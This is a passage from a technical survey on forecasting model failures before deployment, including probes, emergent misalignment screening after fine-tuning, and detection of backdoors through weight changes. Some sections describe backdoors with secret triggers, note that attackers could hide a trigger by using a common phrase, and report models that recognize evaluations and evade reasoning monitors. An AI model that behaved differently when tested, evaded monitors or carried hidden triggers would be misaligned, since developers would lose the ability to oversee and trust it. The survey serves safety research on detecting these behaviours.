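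Internal measurements are also useful when all the networks share the same settings. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front and produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead starts the question with "Doesn't". The training sentences are consistent with both rules.

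The predictor was an attention head that attends strongly to the main clause's auxiliary, and its AUC was 0.76. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 percent mostly followed the intended rule. The reported figures imply that about 40 percent of the other 20 did too. Such a head is therefore evidence that a model will follow the intended rule, but a developer who relied on it would often be wrong.

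An attention head can predict that a network will follow a rule without helping it do so. Li and colleagues tested whether heads help by forcing every head in the parenthesis networks to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads had attended to violations in the new strings then followed the nesting rule less. Networks with what Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, which attend to the other positions in these strings, followed the rule more, so those heads had been reducing the behavior they predict.

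Li and colleagues describe this as an existence proof rather than a general result. They had sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead sorted them by behaviour on training-like strings, as a forecast requires, the same change tended to reduce nesting for both types. In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

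### Checking whether a model still uses its usual method

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a single answer is correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of how the model solves them.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The answer is the name that appears only once. Internally, the model represents whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, uses this intermediate variable:

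1. Find the part of the activations that holds the variable in familiar prompts. Copying this part from one prompt to another should change the answer in the way the method predicts.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, such as a similar sentence in another language, and record the same part of the activations.
3. Copy it into a familiar prompt about Maria and Paul. If the unfamiliar prompt calls for the first name, the model should now answer "Maria".
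4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of answers that come out as expected, so 9 out of 10 gives 0.9.

A low score suggests that the model did not compute the variable properly on the unfamiliar prompt and that its answer is less likely to be right.

Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value, "first" or "second", from the same part of the activations. The classifier's confidence on the new prompt is the score. A score of 0.98 is a good sign, while 0.55 suggests that the variable has no clear value.

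Huang and colleagues compared these scores with the model's own confidence in its answer and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some probes used the causal features, which are the activations that hold the variables. Others used background features, which don't hold the variables. The table gives AUCs for one shift in each task. Here the AUC is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one.

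| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Probe on causal features | Probe on background features | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Price ranges, in another currency format | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Facts, with different worked examples | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
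| Following an instruction, rephrased | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifted settings. On familiar inputs, its AUC averaged 0.90 over the five tasks, compared with 0.80 for the model's confidence and 0.77 for value probing.

The probes allow a cleaner comparison of features because they all use the same method. Across the ten shifts, their average AUC was 0.78 with causal features and 0.68 with background features. Probes that used the activations at the last prompt token, a common choice, averaged 0.88 on familiar inputs but only 0.71 after the shifts.

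Both of Huang and colleagues' methods score a model's answer to an input it has already received, so they work as alarms. A developer could run them before deployment on a collection of unusual prompts, but would have to guess which prompts to collect. Both methods also require knowing how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which cover many subjects, researchers know little beyond how the model selects among the options. On familiar exam questions, the model's confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation.

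### Whether a predictor has to be causal

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are a counterexample, at least for the question Li and colleagues asked, which involved comparing many networks. A head can indicate which rule a network has learned, even if the network doesn't use the head to make its predictions, if the same course of training produced both the head and the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest.

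This kind of correlation can fail when training changes. The AUC of the hierarchical-head rule fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on networks with new settings, and it could fall further with a new architecture. A background feature may correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts only because of how people wrote those prompts. Features that help produce the answer are more likely to stay informative, and the probe results support this.

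But a feature can help cause a model's answer without being a good predictor of whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted its correctness. The model probably computes these representations easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

Causal tests on familiar data can also mislead. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention in their parenthesis networks, accuracy on training-like strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, while accuracy on the new strings often changed a lot. The two changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.24. Someone who ran the test only on training-like strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Evidence that a predictor plays a causal role is therefore a reason to test it on new networks or new kinds of input, but it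 can't replace that test.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's dispositions in unwanted ways. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on a target task consistently caused misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90 percent of the task performance. A signal that showed when to stop would therefore be useful.

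In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict how harmless its answers will be after fine-tuning on risky financial advice or insecure code. They gave evaluation questions to Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, recorded the activations on the question alone, and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. A linear regression then used the 150 numbers to predict how harmless the fine-tuned models' answers to each question would be, as scored from 0 to 100 by another language model.

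On questions not used for fitting, R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. In the best case, the typical error was 16 points, compared with 24 points for always guessing the average. The activations therefore contain some information about which questions the model will answer poorly. But the method was compared only with guessing the average and with randomly shuffled scores, so a simpler description of each question, such as its topic, might predict the scores equally well.

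The regression needs scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could test that model on some questions and predict its behaviour on others. The study does not show that anyone could predict, before fine-tuning, whether a new dataset will misalign a model.

Training loss was a simpler signal of how misaligned the model had become. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Lower training loss went with less harmless answers to 320 questions about harmful topics (correlation about 0.75). The signal works within a single model and dataset because the loss then mostly reflects how thoroughly the model has learned the bad advice. Across datasets, a low loss could equally mean that the model has learned something harmless.

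### Screening fine-tuned checkpoints

Activations can also help screen a fine-tuned model before release. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. Syed ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same 115 prompts and subtracted one version's average activation from the other's. In 99.6 percent of cases, an activation's position along the resulting direction showed which version it came from.

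That figure corresponds to one mistake in 230, but it is less impressive than it sounds because Syed calculated the direction from activations on the same prompts. Any fine-tuning that shifted the activations consistently could give a similar result, even if it didn't make the model misaligned.

Syed therefore fine-tuned a Qwen model on secure code as a control, using the same settings. The separation was 50.0 percent, which is chance, and the effect size was 0.0. This suggests that the direction reflects the content of the training data, but the control covers only one of the four models. An effect size this close to zero is also surprising. If Syed calculated a new direction for this model, it would mean that fine-tuning had hardly moved the model's activations.

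Subtracting the direction from the activations while the models ran reduced the number of bad responses by between 21 and 51, out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had much less effect. But Syed counted a response as bad if it contained code or references to insecure code when the prompt didn't ask for any. Such responses are a sign that training affected how the models answer unrelated prompts, but they may be harmless.

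Directions carried over from one model to another also reduced the spillover, but random directions did about as well. The carried-over directions were more useful for detection. They distinguished the original version of a model from the fine-tuned one 72 to 93 percent of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of models, but only 23 percent of the time in the twelfth. Syed concludes that an auditor could use a direction from one architecture to screen models of another, but not to correct them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tune, which suggests that some reuse across different fine-tunes may be possible.

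Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model before finetuning, they defined seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They defined the harmlessness direction by contrasting activations under instructions to be safe with activations under instructions to ignore safety. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

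Nghiem and colleagues trained a classifier on four datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 exceeded that threshold.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
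|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the weight change, in total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Predictions from seven random directions missed 43.9 percent, so the choice of traits mattered. The poor result for training loss also shows that a signal can work within one dataset but fail across several, as many generalization measures do.

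Nghiem and colleagues also used a better control. They trained all four models on advice about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in one version and safe answers to the same questions in the other. Safe training also moved the activations, and in the Llama model it moved them 72 percent as much as dangerous training did. The classifier still flagged only 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of dangerous ones.

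The classifier rarely gave advance notice of misalignment. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged the problem before the misaligned answers passed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. Its advantage over asking the model the standard questions is therefore that it uses fewer resources, not that it warns earlier. The result is still available before deployment, so a developer could use it to decide which checkpoints to test fully.

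The classifier also depends on having seen similar cases:

- On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it with data from that model, after which it missed 16.4 percent.
- When they changed how much of the network fine-tuning could alter, it missed about 22 percent.
- When they removed nearly all the datasets that cause misalignment from its training, it missed 68 percent.
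- It failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and refitting did not make it reliable.

### What a single misalignment rate hides

All these predictors estimate a single number, such as a harmlessness score or a misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a number can leave out. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination. It excludes test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, is expected to give it.

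If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, EMERGE scores the shift as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 60 to 80 percent scores 0.5 because it is half of the possible increase, while a rise from 10 to 30 percent scores about 0.22.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, producing 104 fine-tunes. They asked each fine-tune the eight open-ended questions that most earlier studies use and calculated the usual single rate from its answers. This rate correlated well with the average shift across eight behaviours (rank correlation 0.84). But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Most of the largest differences were in deception.

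A model's behavior can also change when the usual rate is zero. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 but raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset also gave 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. A monitor that perfectly predicted the usual rate would miss both changes.

This is a problem for the classifier built by Nghiem and colleagues, who used the usual kind of rate to label checkpoints safe or dangerous. They compared its classifications with a separate score based on 140 prompts about seven traits, and the two agreed in 96.4 percent of cases. This agreement suggests that the classifier tracks the overall level of misalignment, but it doesn't show that the classifier would detect a model that had become more deceptive but had not otherwise changed.

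EMERGE is limited because it used language models to judge the answers and ran each fine-tune with a single random seed. Its findings about which models are at risk also differ from earlier ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The studies used different models and different measures, and either could explain the disagreement.

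### Directions in the weight change

The direction of a weight change can be more informative than its total size, which was a poor signal in the checkpoint study. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. If ΔW is the difference in one layer, fine-tuning changes that layer's output for an activation a by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate directions and ranks them by how much they change the output.

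For example, let ΔW have rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). The output then changes by a₁ × (3, 4), where a₁ is the first entry of a. The change is always along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so an activation that points strongly that way may indicate that the new behaviour is active.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. As ordinary text runs through the model, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. They flag a new input if any of its cosine similarities falls outside the recorded range for that direction, and then widen the range to include it.

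The false-alarm rate falls as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs all come from the same source, the nth input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the limit is about 0.26 percent.

The method was tested on models with two kinds of hidden change. A backdoored model stops following its safety rules when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. An unlearned model has been through training meant to remove its knowledge of a topic, and the method should flag questions about that topic.

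| Change made by fine-tuning | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, four models with small added weight matrices | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, a fifth such model with several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, through poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
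| Unlearning harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

These results are strong for a method that needs no examples of the trigger. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a rival method that uses only the model's outputs caught between 0.3 and 32 percent of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent.

Zhong and Raghunathan think the 67 percent result was low because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary text. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The alarm treats anything it has already processed as normal, so an attacker could make a trigger harder to detect by choosing a common phrase.

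This measurement can detect a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. It can often do so before the model writes anything, which leaves time to block the answer. The weights alone did not reveal the trigger.

The same directions can be used to make limited predictions. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and examined the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama had 2 and OLMo had 1. When they gave the models 50 prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

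An audit like this can find only behaviours that the sample conversations bring out. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that it cannot detect a backdoor if no conversation in the sample contains the trigger.

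## What a deployment decision would need

A developer with a finished model can release it, hold it back or test it further. A measurement is useful if it leads to a better choice than the developer would have made without it, and a correlation with failure doesn't establish that. Even if a measure correctly identified which of two models generalizes worse in 90 percent of pairs, a developer with one model would still need to know what cutoff to use and how many bad models fall below it.

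For a measurement to inform a release, the developer would need:

- a threshold fixed before measuring the model
- the share of failing models that pass the threshold, and the share of sound models that don't
- results on the kind of shift and the kind of model that the decision concerns
- information that cheaper tests don't already provide
- evidence that the measurement still works after developers start training or choosing models to do well on it.

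### Screening 100 models

Suppose 100 models have passed the usual tests and 5 of them will fail in use. A marker with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity flags 80 percent of the failing models and passes 80 percent of the sound ones.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Passed | 1 | 76 | 77 |

A flagged model has a 17 percent chance of failing, and an unflagged model has a 1.3 percent chance. If the developer discards every flagged model, it loses 19 sound models to avoid 4 failures. That is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 4.75 times as bad as losing a sound model. The marker looks more useful if the developer tests flagged models further instead of discarding them. Testing all 23 thoroughly would find 4 of the 5 failures, while testing 23 models picked at random would find about one.

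When failures are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. If only 1 percent of models fail, the same marker flags 8 failing models and 198 sound ones out of 1,000, so a flagged model has only a 4 percent chance of failing.

Estimating these rates requires many failures. If a marker flagged 4 of the 5 failing models in a study, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 28 to 99 percent.

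A marker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate also have to hold among models that passed ordinary tests. Suppose 20 models would fail in use and held-out testing catches 15 of them. A marker that flags the same 15 and 1 of the other 5 has an overall sensitivity of 80 percent. Among the 5 that held-out testing missed, its sensitivity is only 20 percent. This is the same as its false-alarm rate, so among models that passed held-out testing, the marker is no better than flagging at random.

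A good marker can also become unreliable when developers use it to select models. Suppose a developer retrains a flawed model until a version passes, and each version keeps the flaw but has an independent 20 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Some measures are even easier to pass, because rescaling a network's layers can change its AlphaHat or ordinary sharpness without changing its answers.

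### Accuracy on familiar data

The easiest alternative to measuring a network's internals is measuring its held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that across many datasets, networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data, and that the relationship is nearly linear. Researchers call this accuracy-on-the-line. Where this holds, a developer can simply pick the model with the best held-out accuracy.

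*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In one experiment, networks decided whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour was also a clue to the label, but a less reliable one in the shifted test than in training. Networks that did better on familiar digits also did better on shifted ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when more labels were wrong.

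They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the region partly predicted the label and each label had a 50 percent chance of being corrupted. The reversal appeared only among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when the networks had not fitted all the noisy labels.

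The explanation is easiest to follow in a linear classifier. The real features of an example can't account for a wrong label, so the classifier fits the label using nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. Suppose the output for a star is 10, and any positive output means "star". Each nuisance feature has a weight of 1, and the shift lowers each feature's value by 0.2 on average. With 10 nuisance features, the output falls to about 8 and the answer is still right, but with 100 it falls to about −10 and the answer is wrong.

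In the linear experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, larger noisy training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because the classifier used more nuisance features to fit the additional wrong labels.

Held-out accuracy also misleads when the models were trained in different ways. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 networks trained on ImageNet's class labels with 39 trained on pictures and text. The second group often did better on shifted pictures despite similar or lower accuracy on ImageNet.

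An alternative is to measure how bad a network's mistakes are. This method places the classes in a tree, such as the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings, and finds the lowest category that contains both the right answer and the network's answer. The score is the depth of the right answer minus the depth of that category. If "ostrich" is at depth 8, "bird" at depth 5 and "animal" at depth 2, calling an ostrich a flamingo scores 8 − 5 = 3, because both are birds, while calling it a lion scores 8 − 2 = 6. The experiments use a measure of information in place of depth. A network that confuses ostriches with lions may be relying on the grass in the background. The average score over a network's mistakes on ImageNet had a strong linear correlation with accuracy on five shifted datasets.

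This method needs no deployment data and no access to the network's internals, so any internal measure for the same job should have to outperform it. However, it would not help with the star-and-moon networks, because with only two classes every mistake is equally bad, and the location network makes no mistakes on familiar pictures.

### Forecasts from unlabelled inputs

A developer who can collect inputs from the deployment setting, even without labels, can use more methods. One is Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold (average thresholded confidence). Another uses agreement between models. As Sanyal and colleagues explain, Baek and colleagues found that how often two networks agree on familiar data predicts how often they agree on shifted data.

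Measuring agreement between networks requires no labels, so one can fit a line relating agreement on new inputs to agreement on familiar ones, then use that line to forecast accuracy. Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90 percent of familiar inputs agree on 70 percent of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80 percent of familiar inputs agree on 50 percent of new ones. For a network with 85 percent accuracy on familiar inputs, the forecast would be 60 percent accuracy on new ones. The forecast is right only if accuracy follows the same line as agreement.

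*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of such methods, covering ten methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it reports Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table shows four of the methods. None of the ten uses the weights, and only feature dispersion uses hidden activations. It groups the inputs by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups are.

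| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Feature dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| A new collection of ImageNet photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Art and cartoons of ImageNet classes | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.75 |
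| Portraits of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 0.78 |
| Online comments, by demographic group | 0.81 | 0.82 | not tested | −0.85 |

Nearly every method did well on corrupted images, which earlier studies used most, but results on natural shifts were mixed. Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets and thresholded confidence did so on 19, but both did badly on portraits and X-rays.

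Most blond people in the training portraits were women, so the networks learned to associate blond hair with women. They tended to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so confidence could not be used to detect these errors. When Yu and colleagues instead ranked models on single classes of another dataset without such a shortcut, the average correlation for each class was between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods are therefore weakest at predicting the failure in the star-and-moon example, where a network is confidently wrong because its shortcut has stopped working.

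The way the test sets were built probably made some results worse. One method compares the mix of predicted labels on the new data with the mix of true labels in the validation data, and it had a correlation of −0.92 on the portraits. Every person in that test set is blond. A network that mislabels most of them as "not blond" gets a better score than one that labels them correctly, because its mix of labels is closer to the validation mix.

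Feature dispersion did best of the four on the tissue slides, portraits and X-rays, which suggests that activations contain information that the answers lack. But it ranked models almost backwards on the online comments and exceeded 0.7 on only 7 of the 29 datasets. A developer without labels would not have known whether its ranking was right for a given dataset.

### From a ranking to an estimate

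Release rules usually set a minimum for accuracy itself, such as 85 percent. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy and other scores from unlabelled data with a tool called MOVAL. MOVAL mainly differs from older confidence methods by calibrating each predicted class separately. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single threshold may suit neither.

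Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right about 95 percent of the lesions it calls harmless and 60 percent of those it calls cancerous. MOVAL would set one confidence threshold that 95 percent of the "harmless" answers exceed and another that 60 percent of the "cancerous" answers exceed. At a new hospital, 720 of the classifier's 800 "harmless" answers and 80 of its 200 "cancerous" answers exceed their thresholds. That is 800 of 1,000 answers, so the estimated accuracy is 80 percent.

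Across three classification tasks, using separate thresholds reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A version that combines several methods had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. One task used skin images from seven datasets that were not used in training.

If a model must be 85 percent accurate and its estimated accuracy is 87 percent, an average error of 3 points would still leave a developer unsure whether it meets the requirement. Estimates of sensitivity, which often matters more than accuracy in medicine, were off by 15.8 points on average. When the test pictures came only from the two rarest classes in one dataset, calibrating by class reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to act on.

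Li and colleagues say MOVAL can inform safe deployment but can't guarantee it. They designed it for changes in image acquisition, such as a new scanner, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is more severe.

A low average error can also hide dangerous overestimates of performance. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that this often happens with several estimators under large shifts. They instead refine an error bound based on disagreement between the network and a second classifier. When some deployment inputs resemble the training data, the second classifier has to agree with the network on some inputs and disagree on similar ones, which can make the bound needlessly pessimistic. Mishra and Liu give less weight to disagreement on deployment inputs that resemble the training data, and they report that the bound becomes tighter and stays reliable.

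### A statistical test for release

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, come closest to the first two requirements, because their method has a threshold and an error rate that the developer sets in advance. It works as follows:

1. On labelled familiar data, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether each answer is right. It uses 12 signals, such as the highest class probability and the difference between the top two logits.
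2. Use the regression to estimate accuracy on a separate test set and on the user's unlabelled data.
3. Choose a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and a rate of false approvals, such as 5 percent.
4. Start from the assumption that accuracy has dropped by more than m. Approve the model only if the estimates would be unlikely under that assumption. Otherwise, report that the result is inconclusive.

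With large samples and a false-approval rate of 5 percent, the test approves the model if

(estimated accuracy on user data − estimated accuracy on test data + m) / standard error

is at least 1.65. Suppose the estimates are 88.5 and 90 percent and m is 3 points. With 1,000 examples in each set, the standard error might be 0.89 points. The result is then 1.5/0.89 = 1.68, and the test approves the model. With 500 examples in each set, the standard error would be 1.26 points and the result 1.19, which is inconclusive. Too little data therefore leads to caution rather than approval.

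The 5 percent guarantee depends on the regression being as well calibrated on the user's data as on familiar data. If it overestimates accuracy on the user's data by 2 points, the true drop in the example is 3.5 points, and the model would pass a test it should have failed. Pouget and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the 2 points from the margin, but measuring the overestimate requires labels from the user. They state that no guarantee is possible without such calibration.

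The tests used the filter without this correction, with a margin of zero. In nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images, it never approved a network whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, although it sometimes approved one with a smaller drop. On images from new times and regions, the rate of false approvals was 1.8 percent. The tests reuse three trained networks and 46 sets of user images, so they provide less evidence than 29,000 independent tests would.

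The filter checks only average accuracy, so a model could pass and still fail badly on a small group of users. It also relies on developers and users to act honestly and provide representative data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that someone could manipulate it, so the last requirement, validity under selection, remains unmet.

### When no deployment data exist

All of these estimates need inputs from the deployment setting. Before a first release, or when nobody knows what the shift will be, a developer may have only the model and familiar data. Internal measures have the fewest alternatives in this situation, but the developer can still use held-out accuracy and the severity of the model's mistakes.

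Internal measurements can mostly help developers choose what to test. They can rank candidate models, although in the corrupted-picture benchmark their lead over validation accuracy was within the margin of error, and the geometric rule's 73 percent success rate on new classes was barely higher than the rate from always choosing the older weights. They can also suggest a distribution shift to test. For example, if a probe finds an object's location in a layer, the developer has a reason to test pictures in which location and class are no longer correlated.

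The classifier that screens fine-tuned language models along seven trait directions comes closer to meeting the requirements than most internal measures, but it failed on a larger model until its developers refitted it. A developer using such a measure on a new model will therefore probably need some labelled failures from that model or closely related models.

### Detecting a failure and warning of one

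An alarm needs both a low error rate and enough lead time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues studied lead time in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), using language models that get stuck in a repeating loop until they reach the length limit. They marked the token (a word or piece of a word) where each loop began and checked whether an alarm came before or after it.

Researchers used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. They applied a linear probe to one layer's activations as each token was generated. They set the probe's threshold on validation data so that at most 5 percent of healthy responses would raise an alarm, and then kept it fixed.

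The baseline is a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit. It can't give advance warning, but nearly every response that reaches the limit is a loop. The AUC in the table measures separation between looping and healthy responses.

| Model | Alarm | AUC | First alarm before the loop | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the start |
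| Apertus | Probe | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | Length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length limit | 1.000 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The AUC hardly distinguishes a useful warning from an alarm that comes thousands of tokens too late. It also worked poorly for choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUC on validation data and compared this ranking with the share of the 256 tokens before each loop that each probe flagged on test data. The rank correlation (τ) was only 0.33. When they ranked the probes by that share on validation data instead, it was 0.94.

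The probes for Apertus and Llama gave real warnings, since random alarms would have come before the loop only 25 and 34 percent of the time. On Mistral, most alarms came after the loop had started, so the same kind of probe mostly detected loops already under way. On prompts from new sources, the share of alarms that came before the loop fell to 20 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral.

Because loops made up only about 3 percent of Apertus's test responses, a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent means roughly 200 false alarms alongside 116 true ones. About 76 of the true alarms came early enough to prevent the loop. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but not if it sends each flagged response to a person.

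Like the methods of Huang and colleagues, even the early alarms assess a model's response to a particular prompt and do not estimate how often it will fail in use.

### What developers use

Language-model developers rely heavily on behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, deception, obedience to restrictions and behaviour in realistic work environments. OpenAI also tries to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This simulation is a direct alternative to forecasts based on measurements inside the network, because it tests the model on inputs close to those it will receive.

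A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize a test).

Evaluation awareness is a reason to want evidence beyond behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. It could pass 10,000 recognizable tests, and running more of them would not reveal the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

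Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used activations to look for this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for training two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the text must contain.

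During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognized an evaluation without saying so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. The tool helped auditors understand the model's behaviour in tests, but it did not provide a failure rate for deployment.

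Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools for turning internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

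These tools use activations rather than norms, sharpness or eigenvalue spectra. The headings in the GPT-6 Astra card's chapters on model safety, robustness, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability don't mention any weight-space measure either. OpenAI could still use one, since headings don't list every measurement, but they give no sign that one influenced the release.
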